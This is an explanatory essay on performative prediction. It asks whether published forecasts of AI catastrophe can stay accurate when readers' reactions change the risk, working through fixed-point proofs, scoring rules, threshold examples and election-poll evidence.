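# Can public forecasts of AI catastrophe be both accurate and influential?

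## What it means for a forecast to change what it predicts

Some forecasts change the events they describe. When a navigation service shows a clear road, for example, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. Economists noticed the problem in the 1920s, sociologists gave it its best-known name, *self-fulfilling prophecy*, in the 1940s, and computer scientists have studied it as *performative prediction* since 2020. Forecasts of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) are a recent case. The people who publish them mostly want readers to do something about the danger, and if readers do, the forecast may stop being true.

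Suppose a respected scientific body publishes a forecast of a 30% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years. In response, governments require safety tests and slow down the largest projects, and the chance drops to 15%. Whether the forecast was accurate depends on which probability the body meant to state. The 30% figure may have been exactly right for the danger before anyone had read the report, but it was double the true figure for the danger once the report was in circulation.

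### Public predictions and the response function

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the distinction between public and private predictions to the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who drew it in 1954. A *public prediction* is one that the people whose actions decide the outcome can read. A *private prediction* is hidden from them, so it has no effect on events. The paper uses a *response function*, which takes a published prediction as input and returns the outcome that follows. That outcome is a quantity, such as a price or a vote share. An AI catastrophe either happens or does not, so it is more useful here for the function to take and return probabilities. R(p) is then the true probability of the catastrophe once someone has published the probability p.

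The event has probability q if nobody publishes a forecast, and probability R(p) if someone publishes the forecast p and people react to it. A forecast is *self-fulfilling* if publishing it makes the event more likely (R(p) > q) and *self-defeating* if publishing it makes the event less likely (R(p) < q). It is *self-consistent* if the published number is still right after people have reacted to it (R(p) = p), which makes p a fixed point of R.

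A self-defeating forecast can still be accurate. Suppose the risk would be q = 30% with no forecast, and every ten points of published risk frighten governments into removing five points of real risk, so that R(p) = 30% − p/2. Publishing 30% lowers the risk to 15%, so the forecast is 15 points too high. Publishing 20% lowers the risk to 20%, so the forecast is exactly right. The 20% forecast is self-defeating because it reduces the risk by a third, and self-consistent because it matches the risk that remains. A warning can therefore in principle be both accurate and influential, provided that a self-consistent number exists and the forecaster can find it. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved in 1954 that such a number exists whenever the response function has no jumps.

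In the same example, the accurate forecast leaves a 20% risk of catastrophe, and the exaggerated one leaves 15%. A forecaster who cares more about preventing the catastrophe than about being right therefore has a reason to exaggerate, which gives readers who know this a reason to discount the forecast.

### What accuracy means for a probability

A single outcome can't refute a forecast of 30%, so the accuracy of probabilities has to be judged over many forecasts. A forecaster has good *calibration* if events given a probability of x per cent happen x per cent of the time, so about thirty of a hundred events given 30% should occur. Checking this takes a lot of data. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms, in which the forecasts generally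 matched the observed rates but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

Calibration alone is a weak test, since someone who gives every day the average chance of rain will pass it. Forecasters therefore also use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

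Lower is better, and a forecaster's record is the average over all questions. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score is also a *proper scoring rule*, which means that stating one's true belief is the best policy. To see why, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is b and reports p. The score they should expect is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b).

The last term, b(1 − b), does not depend on the reported probability p, and (p − b)² is smallest when p = b, so honest reporting gives the best expected score. But this argument assumes that b stays fixed as p varies. When publishing p changes the probability of the event, b(1 − b) changes too, and honest reporting is no longer guaranteed to give the best expected score.

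Scoring rules can barely test a forecast of a catastrophe that can happen only once. Suppose one body publishes a 30% chance of catastrophe within ten years and a rival publishes 1%. If no catastrophe occurs, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.0001, where lower is better. The lowest forecast always scores best when nothing happens. Yet ten years without a catastrophe have a 70% chance of occurring if the risk is 30%, and an 85% chance if it is 15%. Such a decade is therefore only weak evidence for the lower figure, and it can't show whether the risk was low all along or fell because people acted.

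### Morgenstern's objection and Merton's definition

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this feedback made reliable economic forecasting impossible. In the 1920s, many of his colleagues hoped to predict the economy with new statistical methods, and the Harvard Economic Service issued forecasts based on a set of curves. In his 1928 book on forecasting, Morgenstern dismissed the curves because he thought an economy was too complex to show such regular patterns. His deeper objection was that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman 2014, *Fortune Tellers*).

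Morgenstern argued that a forecast with authority and reach causes economic activity, which changes the outcome. The forecaster might publish a figure corrected for this reaction, but people will react to that figure too, so it will need another correction, and so on without end. Morgenstern illustrated the regress with Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty by train. If Holmes plans to ride to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off earlier. But Moriarty can work that out, so perhaps Holmes should go to Dover after all. Morgenstern thought the problem got worse when more than two people were guessing at each other.

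Morgenstern was right that a forecaster cannot simply publish a private estimate and expect it to hold. He had much weaker grounds for concluding that forecasting is impossible because the corrections never end. In the example with R(p) = 30% − p/2, a forecaster who starts from 30% and keeps correcting gets 15%, then 22.5%, then 18.75%, then about 20.6%. The corrections never end, but they are harmless because they get ever closer to 20%. Holmes never settles because he has only two places to get off, so each correction moves him from one to the other. Whether AI forecasts resemble the gradual case or the Holmes case depends on how governments and companies respond to warnings, and we cannot determine that in advance from Morgenstern's reasoning.

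While Morgenstern worried about forecasts that fail, the sociologist Robert Merton was more interested in false ones that come true. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) defines the term as a false definition of a situation that provokes new behaviour, which then "makes the originally false conception come true." His main example was a sound bank ruined by a rumour that it was insolvent. He also described a student who is so sure of failing an exam that he worries instead of studying, and fails. Merton held that this happens only in human affairs, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. In a footnote, he used the name "suicidal prophecy" for the opposite case, a prophecy that changes behaviour so much that it fails to come true.

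Merton's definition is narrower than the one in terms of R(p), because it requires a belief that starts out false and becomes true. A published forecast of 30% that raises the real risk from 10% to 20% is self-fulfilling in the wider sense but not in Merton's, because it is still wrong afterwards. The wider sense suits catastrophe forecasts better, since the ten added percentage points are harmful whether or not the forecaster turns out to be right. Later writers have renamed the idea several times. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2009) lists the philosopher Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" among the alternatives.

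Merton also wrote that the prophet of a self-fulfilling prophecy will cite the actual course of events as proof of having been right from the beginning. But if the forecast helped cause those events, its success is poor evidence of skill. Similarly, a warning that proved wrong because people heeded it is poor evidence of incompetence, though the forecaster may find it harder to convince people of this.

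### The AI forecasts now in circulation

Forecasts of AI catastrophe reach the public mainly through expert panels, written scenarios and the statements of prominent individuals.

The best-documented panel is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of 339 computer scientists, economists and other specialists, alongside members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises the newest results on catastrophe, from a survey in May and June 2026. Catastrophe here means that AI directly causes the deaths of over a tenth of humanity within five years. The panelists answered separately for a world of slow progress, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a world of rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental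 and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the panel's overall medians and figures from AIRO, a dashboard on which four leading AI models gave forecasts on a similar question in September.

| Median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
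| LEAP experts, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO (four AI models), overall | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The median expert gave a 62% chance of a much smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Some panelists gave the larger catastrophe a low probability because they expected warning events to bring in protective rules before the death toll got that high. Their forecasts already include a guess about how governments will react to danger. That goes part of the way towards accounting for the effects of a public forecast, although reacting to a disaster is not the same as reacting to a forecast of one.

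The overall medians also depend on how fast the panelists expect AI to improve. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year, and AI did solve one in that time. If that bias persists, the rapid-progress row deserves more weight than the overall medians give it.

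MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey whose figures look very different from LEAP's. The 272 experts surveyed judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each carry at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of catastrophe. According to the University of Queensland (2026), a catastrophe in this survey could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, and $100 billion is a far lower threshold than the loss of a tenth of humanity. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, the count fell from 18 to 5. MIT ties the figure of 18 to "current trajectories", while the university ties it to a world in which nobody acts to reduce the risk. These are the same only if nobody was going to act anyway, so whether the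 forecast allows for its own effect depends on which was meant.

Some forecasts are scenarios, which tell a story instead of giving a number. The best known is *AI 2027*, published on April 3, 2025, by Daniel Kokotajlo (a former OpenAI researcher), Scott Alexander (a blogger), Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 as its AI systems take over more and more of the work of AI research. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

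*AI 2027* states that it is not a recommendation and that "Our goal is predictive accuracy." On the same page, the team hopes to spark a conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures." If that conversation succeeds, developers and governments will depart from the scenario, making the forecast less accurate. The two endings reduce this conflict but don't remove it, because neither has a probability that could be scored. The title also misled some readers. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the team's single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that a year on, the team's expected dates have moved sharply closer. He adds that collective action by companies or governments to slow development would push such dates back again.

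Statements by individuals spread most widely and define the fewest terms, but Paul Christiano's in November 2026 was more careful than most. Christiano pioneered training AI systems on human feedback, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation when he gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in control on Earth, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped the real figure was lower because governments would slow development, but even then he called the risk exceptionally high.

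A week later he gave a shorter-range number, stressing that he spoke as a private citizen. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as seeing "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year, and significantly more than 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. In the same interview he called on developers to stop improving their training algorithms for now, a reaction that would lower the number he had just given. A year without a takeover would do little to show whether 10% or 1% was the better estimate, because that outcome is only 1.1 times as likely if the risk is 1% as it is if the risk is 10%.

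Many people will have seen these forecasts as headlines. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported a "three-year alarm bell", and Wells's subheading was that AI "will probably kill most of us". The closest remark Wells quotes from Christiano is the weaker claim that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. In Toronto, Christiano offered a coin flip for a world that does not slow AI development and no figure for one that does, so his three-year warning gives no single p to compare with R(p). Neither headline mentions that the coin flip depended on the speed of development, and this matters for R(p) because readers react to the number they take away.

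## Checking whether a self-consistent forecast exists

The two 1954 proofs that a self-consistent forecast exists started from different problems. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* studied commodity price forecasts, which affect the price by changing how much suppliers produce. Herbert Simon studied election polls, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate or push them away. The same argument works for both, and it also applies to forecasts of the probability of a catastrophe.

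### The proof for a single number

Suppose that R turns any published probability between 0 and 1 into a true probability between 0 and 1, and that it is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. Define the gap between the truth and the forecast as

g(p) = R(p) − p.

1. If the forecaster publishes p = 0, the gap is R(0). This is zero or more, because no probability is negative.
2. If the forecaster publishes p = 1, the gap is R(1) − 1. This is zero or less, because no probability exceeds 1.
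3. Since R has no jumps, g has none either. By the intermediate value theorem of calculus, a continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere on the way.
4. At that point R(p) = p, so p is self-consistent.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the proof as a drawing exercise. The reader draws a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, adds the diagonal on which the two are equal, and marks one point on the left edge and another on the right edge. The reader can't connect the two points without touching the diagonal, lifting the pencil, or leaving the square.

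If publishing a higher risk always lowers the real risk, g falls as p rises and can equal zero at only one value of p. A warning that reduces the danger therefore has exactly one self-consistent value, provided R is continuous. There can be several self-consistent values when R rises steeply, as it may when publishing a forecast increases the danger.

### Several numbers at once

Real forecasts often contain more than one number. The LEAP experts, for instance, gave separate probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100. A government alarmed by the 2030 figure might pass laws that also lower the risk in 2100, so each true probability can depend on all three published ones. The forecaster can't correct them one at a time, because correcting the first may make the other two wrong. The forecaster also can't apply the intermediate value theorem to each in turn, because the right value for 2030 may jump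 as the 2100 figure changes.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both 1954 papers used, covers this case. If a region is bounded, includes its edges and is convex, any continuous function from the region to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The possible forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 form such a region because all three numbers lie between 0 and 1 and none is smaller than the one before. So if R is continuous, at least one of these forecasts is self-consistent.

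For two probabilities, the reason can be shown with a picture. Each pair that could be published is a point in a square, with an arrow from it to the pair of true probabilities that would follow. If no pair were self-consistent, every arrow would have some length. No arrow on the edge of the square can point out of it, so the arrows would make one full turn over one trip around the edge. The arrows change direction smoothly from place to place, so the number of full turns would stay at one as the loop gradually shrank. But around a small enough loop, all the arrows would point in nearly the same direction and make no full turn. This is a contradiction, so at least one arrow must have no length, and the pair at that point is self-consistent.

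### Correcting a forecast step by step

The theorem guarantees that the number exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. Take the response function

R(p) = 0.40 − 0.35p.

The risk is 40% if the published figure is zero, and every ten points of published risk lead people to remove 3.5 points of real risk. A forecaster who publishes 40% will be wrong, because people's reaction lowers the real risk to 26%. Publishing 26% is also wrong, because people react less to the lower figure and the real risk is 31%. Repeating the correction gives 29%, then 30%, and the figures settle near 29.6%. A published risk p is accurate when p = 0.40 − 0.35p, which gives the same answer, 0.40/1.35.

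Rochberg (1967), in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, suggested that a power series can often represent an endless hierarchy of reactions like this one. Here the series is

0.40 × (1 − 0.35 + 0.35² − 0.35³ + …) = 0.40/1.35.

Each term is the reaction to the one before, and the terms shrink fast enough that their infinite sum is finite.

The slope of R determines whether repeated correction works. Close to a self-consistent forecast p*, each correction multiplies the remaining error by roughly the slope:

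R(p) − p* ≈ slope × (p − p*).

With a slope of −0.35, each correction reverses the sign of the error and shrinks it to about a third of its size. Corrections that start close enough to p* converge to it if the slope there is between −1 and 1. They converge from any starting point if the slope stays safely within those limits everywhere. If the slope is below −1 or above 1, each correction makes the error larger.

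Machine-learning researchers have found a more general form of the same rule. A company that retrains a model on new data may be using data that its previous model influenced, so its position is much like the forecaster's. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a 2020 theorem by Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues, which shows that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model. For a single probability scored by squared error, "weakly enough" means a slope between −1 and 1.

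A self-consistent forecast can exist even when corrections never settle. The philosopher Roger Buck had read the 1954 theorem as claiming that corrections converge, so that the forecaster eventually catches up with the public. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) called this a tempting mistake. Their proof requires R to be continuous and bounded but does not limit how steep it may be.

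A forecaster facing a steep R can choose to correct only part of the error each time. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) describes a similar effect in a model of people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers choosing between two roads. The model swings back and forth forever if they fully correct their expectations after each mistake, but the swings die away if they correct them only partly.

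The forecaster has to make these corrections in their own calculations, before publishing. They can't publish 40%, wait ten years to see whether a catastrophe happens, and then try 26%. Publishing a quick series of revisions wouldn't work either, because readers would probably trust the next number less, which would change R.

### What the forecaster has to know

The 1954 proofs assume that the outcome is bounded and that R is continuous. To use them, the forecaster also has to know R.

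If prices have no upper limit, a self-consistent forecast may not exist. For example, if every forecast made the true price one dollar higher than the forecast, no forecast could be right, however smoothly the price responded to forecasts. A probability can't always exceed its forecast by a fixed amount, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

Continuity is harder to take for granted. In a conclusion quoted by Rochberg, Grunberg and Modigliani wrote that boundedness and continuity are sufficient but not necessary for a self-consistent forecast to exist. They considered both conditions "normally fulfilled in the world about which predictive statements are to be made." That may be reasonable for a market with thousands of suppliers, but a single government deciding whether to halt AI development might not respond continuously to a forecast.

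Knowing R is the hardest requirement to meet. Grunberg and Modigliani claimed only that correct public prediction is possible if correct private prediction is. They added that their argument does not address whether private prediction is possible, which they saw as the main difficulty. For AI catastrophe, that condition is doubtful. The LEAP experts' median estimate of the danger for 2030 was more than ten times as high under rapid AI progress as under slow progress, and these figures do not yet account for how readers will react to the forecast.

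Palacio-Vera adds that the forecaster has to know how far people will believe the published number. Suppose a scientific body assumes full trust, uses the response function R(p) = 0.40 − 0.35p, and publishes 29.6%. If governments trust it only half as much, each ten points of published risk remove 1.75 points of real risk, and the real risk is about 34.8%. The forecast is about five points too low because it is self-consistent only under full trust. At the actual level of trust, the accurate forecast would have been 34.0%.

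Small errors of this kind can also keep a system from settling. Palacio-Vera recounts a 1964 extension of the theory by the economist Rothschild to farm prices, which swing because growers decide what to plant before they know the price. If the public forecast is perfect and suitable stability conditions hold, the swings shrink and the price reaches equilibrium, but with an imperfect forecast it never does. A one-off catastrophe has no such price path, but here too the existence of a correct number doesn't protect a forecaster who publishes a slightly different one.

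An accurate warning also can't remove all of the risk, even when the forecaster knows everything. If R(p) = q − sp, where q is the risk without a warning and s measures how strongly people react, the self-consistent forecast is q/(1 + s). The warning removes about a quarter of the risk when s = 0.35, half when s = 1, and three quarters when s = 3. A forecast of zero would give people no reason to act, so the risk would stay at q and the forecast would be wrong.

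### A government that acts at a threshold

Now suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 50% if government does nothing and 5% if it acts. It acts only when the published forecast exceeds 20%. No number is self-consistent here:

- A forecast of 20% or less leaves government idle, so the true risk is 50%.
- A forecast above 20% makes government act, so the true risk is 5%.

Correcting the forecast only moves it back and forth between 50% and 5%, like Holmes changing his mind about where to leave the train, because publishing either number makes the other the true probability. On the graph, R jumps over the diagonal without touching it, so no published forecast is accurate. The least inaccurate forecast is just above 20%, which is still about 15 points too high.

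Thresholds like this are common. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of school counsellors who assign extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed cut-off. A government's decision may be less mechanical. Ministers disagree, other news intervenes, and a forecast of 21% doesn't guarantee a law that a forecast of 19% rules out. So suppose instead that the chance of action rises smoothly but steeply around 20%. With p in per cent, one such curve is

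chance of action = 1/(1 + e^(20 − p)),

and the true risk in per cent is 50 minus 45 times that chance.

| Published forecast | Chance that government acts | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 12% | 45% |
| 19% | 27% | 38% |
| 20% | 50% | 28% |
| 20.63% | 65% | 20.6% |
| 21% | 73% | 17% |
| 22% | 88% | 10% |

R is now continuous, so a self-consistent forecast must exist. It is about 20.6%. Repeated correction from 50% won't find it, because the slope of R at 20.6% is about −10. A forecaster who knows the curve can find it by repeatedly halving the range. The forecast is higher than the true probability at 50% and at 25%, and lower at 12.5%, so the answer lies between 12.5% and 25%. Further halving gives the number as precisely as the forecaster likes.

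Finding this number requires knowing the government's tolerance for risk very precisely. If the steep part of the curve were centred on 22% instead of 20%, a published forecast of 20.63% would leave a true risk of about 41%, twice the stated figure. Few forecasters of AI catastrophe could claim to know that tolerance to within two percentage points.

With a forecast of 20.6%, government is about 65% likely to act. As the curve gets steeper, the self-consistent forecast moves towards 20% and the chance of action towards two-thirds. The risk is 5% if government acts and 50% if it doesn't, so it averages 20% only when the chance of action is two-thirds.

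An accurate forecast has to leave the government's decision open, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to settle the matter with one accurate warning. A forecast above 20% would be far too high if it were certain to produce action, because the risk would then be 5%. If a forecast of 20% or below were certain to produce no action, the risk would be 50% and the forecast would be far too low. The more reliably a government responds to this kind of warning, the narrower the range of forecasts that leave its decision in doubt.

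A single accurate forecast can prompt the government to act only if the risk that remains afterwards is still above the level that triggers action. For example, if action cut the risk only from 50% to 25%, a forecast of 25% would make the government act and would still be true. When a remedy works well, the forecaster has to choose between a warning that prompts action and one that is accurate. This happens partly because the government treats a forecast that already accounts for its response as the risk of doing nothing. Publishing separate probabilities for action and inaction would avoid this mistake.

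If a forecaster is unsure where the threshold lies, the expected risk may change gradually with p, so there is again a forecast consistent with the forecaster's own beliefs. But if the government does have a sharp threshold, the risk after publication will be either 5% or 50%. An official who knows the threshold will also know that the forecast of 20.6% is wrong, and whether it is too high or too low.

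### Objections to the 1954 proofs

The Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert attacked Simon's paper in 1982. According to MacTutor's *Karl Egil Aubert*, a biography with extracts from the debate, he objected that Simon had used Brouwer's theorem for a single vote share, where the intermediate value theorem would do, and had treated something as continuous that was not. He also accused Simon of assuming that mathematics alone could establish facts about the world, even if only facts about what is possible. Finally, he thought the proof was redundant because everyone already knew from experience that published election forecasts sometimes come true.

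The complaint about Brouwer is correct, but the simpler theorem gives the same result. Aubert (1984) saw the use of Brouwer as part of a wider problem. In *Karl Aubert on mathematical modelling*, he argued that social scientists envied physics and were tempted to imitate its mathematics. He also remarked that, among many academics, nothing works better than a deep theorem to "impress or silence a colleague".

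Simon replied in 1982 and, by Aubert's account, held that a mathematical deduction from empirical premises leads to empirically valid conclusions. Aubert answered in 1983 that this didn't help, because the premise that the reaction function is continuous is "empirically meaningless". He had a point, since no finite number of observations can distinguish a continuous curve from one with very small jumps. The theorem also can't show that any particular public's reaction is continuous. It shows only that if the reaction is continuous, feedback alone does not rule out an accurate forecast. That was still enough to answer Morgenstern, who had thought that feedback always ruled one out.

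The dispute continued after Aubert died in 1990. Simon returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (Simon, 1997). In a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, the cosmologist John D. Barrow insisted that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". He was replying to a reviewer, Steven Durlauf, who had written that this objection missed the point about self-consistent prediction.

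Barrow was right that the theorem doesn't apply directly to discrete outcomes, but a slightly weaker result does. If R jumps over the diagonal, the truth is above the forecast on one side of the jump and below it on the other, so on at least one side the truth is within half the jump's height of the forecast. Some forecast therefore has an error of at most about half of R's largest jump. In an electorate of a million people who change their minds at different points, the vote share moves in steps of one millionth, and some forecast is right to within a single vote. This also partly answers Aubert's complaint, because one can estimate the size of the jumps without deciding whether the curve is perfectly continuous.

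The objection is stronger for AI catastrophe, because a few governments and companies might largely determine the outcome. The threshold example has a jump of 45 points, so the weaker result guarantees only that the error is at most 22.5 points. Aubert's remark about redundancy is also no longer persuasive here. Past elections show that a public election forecast can come true, but there is no record of public forecasts of human catastrophe, so we have to rely more on the theoretical argument.

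Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, took up Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of markets under uncertainty. The main result was that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

Using more data can cause trouble, as a much simpler example than Jordan's shows. Suppose a forecaster sees the confidential result of an AI safety test, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The risk of catastrophe is 10% after a good result and 30% after a bad one, but if governments learn of a bad result, they reduce the risk to 10%.

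If the forecaster publishes different numbers for the two results, governments can work out which result occurred. They act after a bad result, which lowers the risk to 10%, the same as after a good result, so the two numbers should have been the same. If the forecaster publishes the same number for both results, governments learn nothing and don't act. The risks are then 10% and 30%, so the numbers should have been different. No forecast based on the test is therefore right for both results. A forecaster who ignores the test and always publishes 20% will be right on average.

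Continuity fails in this example because governments can infer the result from even a tiny difference between the two numbers, and they react to what they infer as well as to the size of the forecast. This could easily happen with AI, where outsiders know that some forecasters have seen evidence from inside the laboratories.

### Randomised forecasts

If a forecaster chooses numbers partly at random, R doesn't need to be continuous. Perdomo proved that randomised forecasts can always be calibrated, up to an error that shrinks as more forecasts are made, as long as the outcome is bounded. This holds however many jumps R has. The forecaster doesn't need to know R beforehand, and can learn by publishing forecasts and observing the outcomes.

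In Perdomo's example, the true probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast, so no single forecast is right. But a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 50% and a very slightly higher number will be one point too low half the time and one point too high the other half, so the forecasts match the outcomes on average.

Choosing the forecast at random also works in the example where government acts only above 20%. Suppose the forecaster publishes 20% with probability 35% and 21% with probability 65%. Publishing 20% leaves the risk at 50%, and publishing 21% lowers it to 5%. The average forecast and the average risk are then both about 20.7%. As the higher number moves closer to 20%, the chance of action approaches two-thirds, just as it did when the government's response was smooth but very steep. Here, though, the uncertainty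 about whether government will act comes from the forecaster's random choice.

The general method relies on many repeated forecasts. In one version, the forecaster keeps a running balance of past errors, giving more weight to those made with forecasts close to the number being considered. A positive balance means that events happened more often than those forecasts suggested. The forecaster publishes 0% or 100% if the balance has the same sign throughout the range or is already zero at the relevant end, and otherwise publishes a number at which the balance is zero. Because the weights vary smoothly, the intermediate value theorem guarantees that such a number exists whenever the balance changes sign. Simon needed the public's reaction to be continuous, whereas Perdomo needs only the forecaster's balance to be. After n rounds, the forecaster picks one of the n past forecasting rules at random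 and uses it for the next forecast.

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. When the forecast was 20%, the event happened half the time, and when it was 21%, the event happened one time in twenty. Perdomo's criterion doesn't detect this in the limit because its tests vary smoothly with the forecast, so they can't distinguish two forecasts that are almost equal. Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass all these tests and still be almost useless for predicting which events will happen.

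The number of repetitions required is a more serious problem for catastrophe forecasts. One of Perdomo's bounds implies that about 25,000 outcomes are enough to bring the average forecast within five percentage points of the average outcome with 95% confidence. The bound is conservative, and far fewer would probably be enough. But even an ordinary opinion poll needs about 400 responses for that margin of error, and a catastrophe as the LEAP survey defines it, killing more than a tenth of humanity, could not happen hundreds of times. Randomisation could help someone who forecasts minor AI incidents every month, if the public's reactions stay much the same from one month to the next.

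With a single catastrophe, the forecaster randomises only once, and that choice determines the risk everyone faces. A body that publishes 20% can't defend it by pointing out that it might have published 21%, because readers of the 20% forecast face a 50% risk. Randomising would also be hard to justify to them, because about a third of the time the body would publish a number that government wouldn't act on, knowing that a forecast one point higher would have cut the risk to 5%.

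## Estimating how readers react: the evidence from election polls

To find a self-consistent number, a forecaster has to estimate R. Researchers have measured people's reactions to forecasts most often in elections. Pollsters publish forecasts before nearly every vote, the result follows within days, and occasionally law or geography happens to let some voters see a forecast that others can't.

### How polls can change votes and turnout

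A published forecast can move votes towards the candidate it shows ahead (a *bandwagon effect*) or away from that candidate (an *underdog effect*). Simon's 1954 proof allowed for both. A forecast can also lower turnout if people who think the result is settled don't vote.

The usual explanation for bandwagons is that people like to be on the winning side. *Asymmetric Information and the Electoral Momentum of Public Opinion Polls* (Cukierman, 1986) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on a wish to conform. In its model, voters care about competence as well as policy, but only some know how competent each candidate is. The others can't trust candidates' claims about themselves, so they take a lead in the polls as a sign that better-informed people think well of the leader. This inference is reasonable but partly mistaken, because a lead can also come from a change in the public's political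 views. If the country moves to the right, uninformed voters mistake some of the right-wing candidate's new lead for a sign of competence, and their votes increase the lead.

Underdog effects may come from sympathy for the losing side, or from a wish to stop one party becoming too powerful. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, 2022) compared several such motives among 1,007 Polish voters. They named their preferred party a month before the 2019 election and reported their vote afterwards. People who did badly on a political quiz were more likely to move from a trailing party to a leading one, which fits Cukierman's account. People who cared more about equality were more likely to move the other way. A desire to belong predicted neither kind of switch. These effects were small, and the survey couldn't show that polls had caused anyone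 to switch.

For turnout, political scientists use a simple model in which a person votes if

P × B + D > C.

P is the chance that this one vote decides the election, B is the benefit of winning, D is the satisfaction of doing one's duty, and C is the cost of voting. A forecast that makes the race look settled lowers P. P is already almost zero in any large election, but Gelman (2020) argues in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* that lowering it can still matter, because B can be enormous for people who care about the whole country. A larger electorate makes P smaller but also means more people benefit, so P × B need not be close to zero.

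Lower turnout changes the vote share only if a larger fraction of one side stays at home. Suppose 52 of 100 voters support the leader, and three of those 52 stay at home because victory looks certain. The leader then gets 49 votes out of 97, or 50.5%. This looks like an underdog effect in the totals, although nobody has changed their mind.

### Experiments with invented elections

*Bandwagon and Underdog Effects in Minimal-Information Elections* (Fleitas, 1971) describes an early experiment in which poll results alone did not make people switch their votes. They switched only when Fleitas added information meant to arouse their emotions. The commentary around a forecast may therefore matter more than the number.

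Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, studied how people react to different ways of presenting an election forecast. They described an invented US Senate race to 4,151 people and told them that one candidate shared most of their views. Some participants saw that candidate's projected vote share, some saw the candidate's chance of winning, and some saw both. All the figures came from the same simulated polls, in which 55% of the vote corresponded to an 87% chance of winning.

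| Forecast shown | Average vote share participants expected | Average chance of winning they gave |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the 87% chance of winning expected a landslide. Some had probably mistaken the chance of winning for a vote share, since 8.6% of those who saw only a chance of winning estimated a vote share within a point of that number. A forecaster therefore can't estimate R from a forecast's content alone, because two equivalent statements of the same forecast can leave readers with very different beliefs.

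The second experiment tested behaviour in a game with 1,171 players. Each player started with $15 and joined a team in each of five rounds. Voting cost $1, and each player gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw an invented forecast of their team's vote share and its chance of winning. When the chance of winning was 20 percentage points away from even, players were 3.4 points less likely to vote, and when it was 40 points away, they were 6.9 points less likely. Changes in the forecast vote share had no detectable effect.

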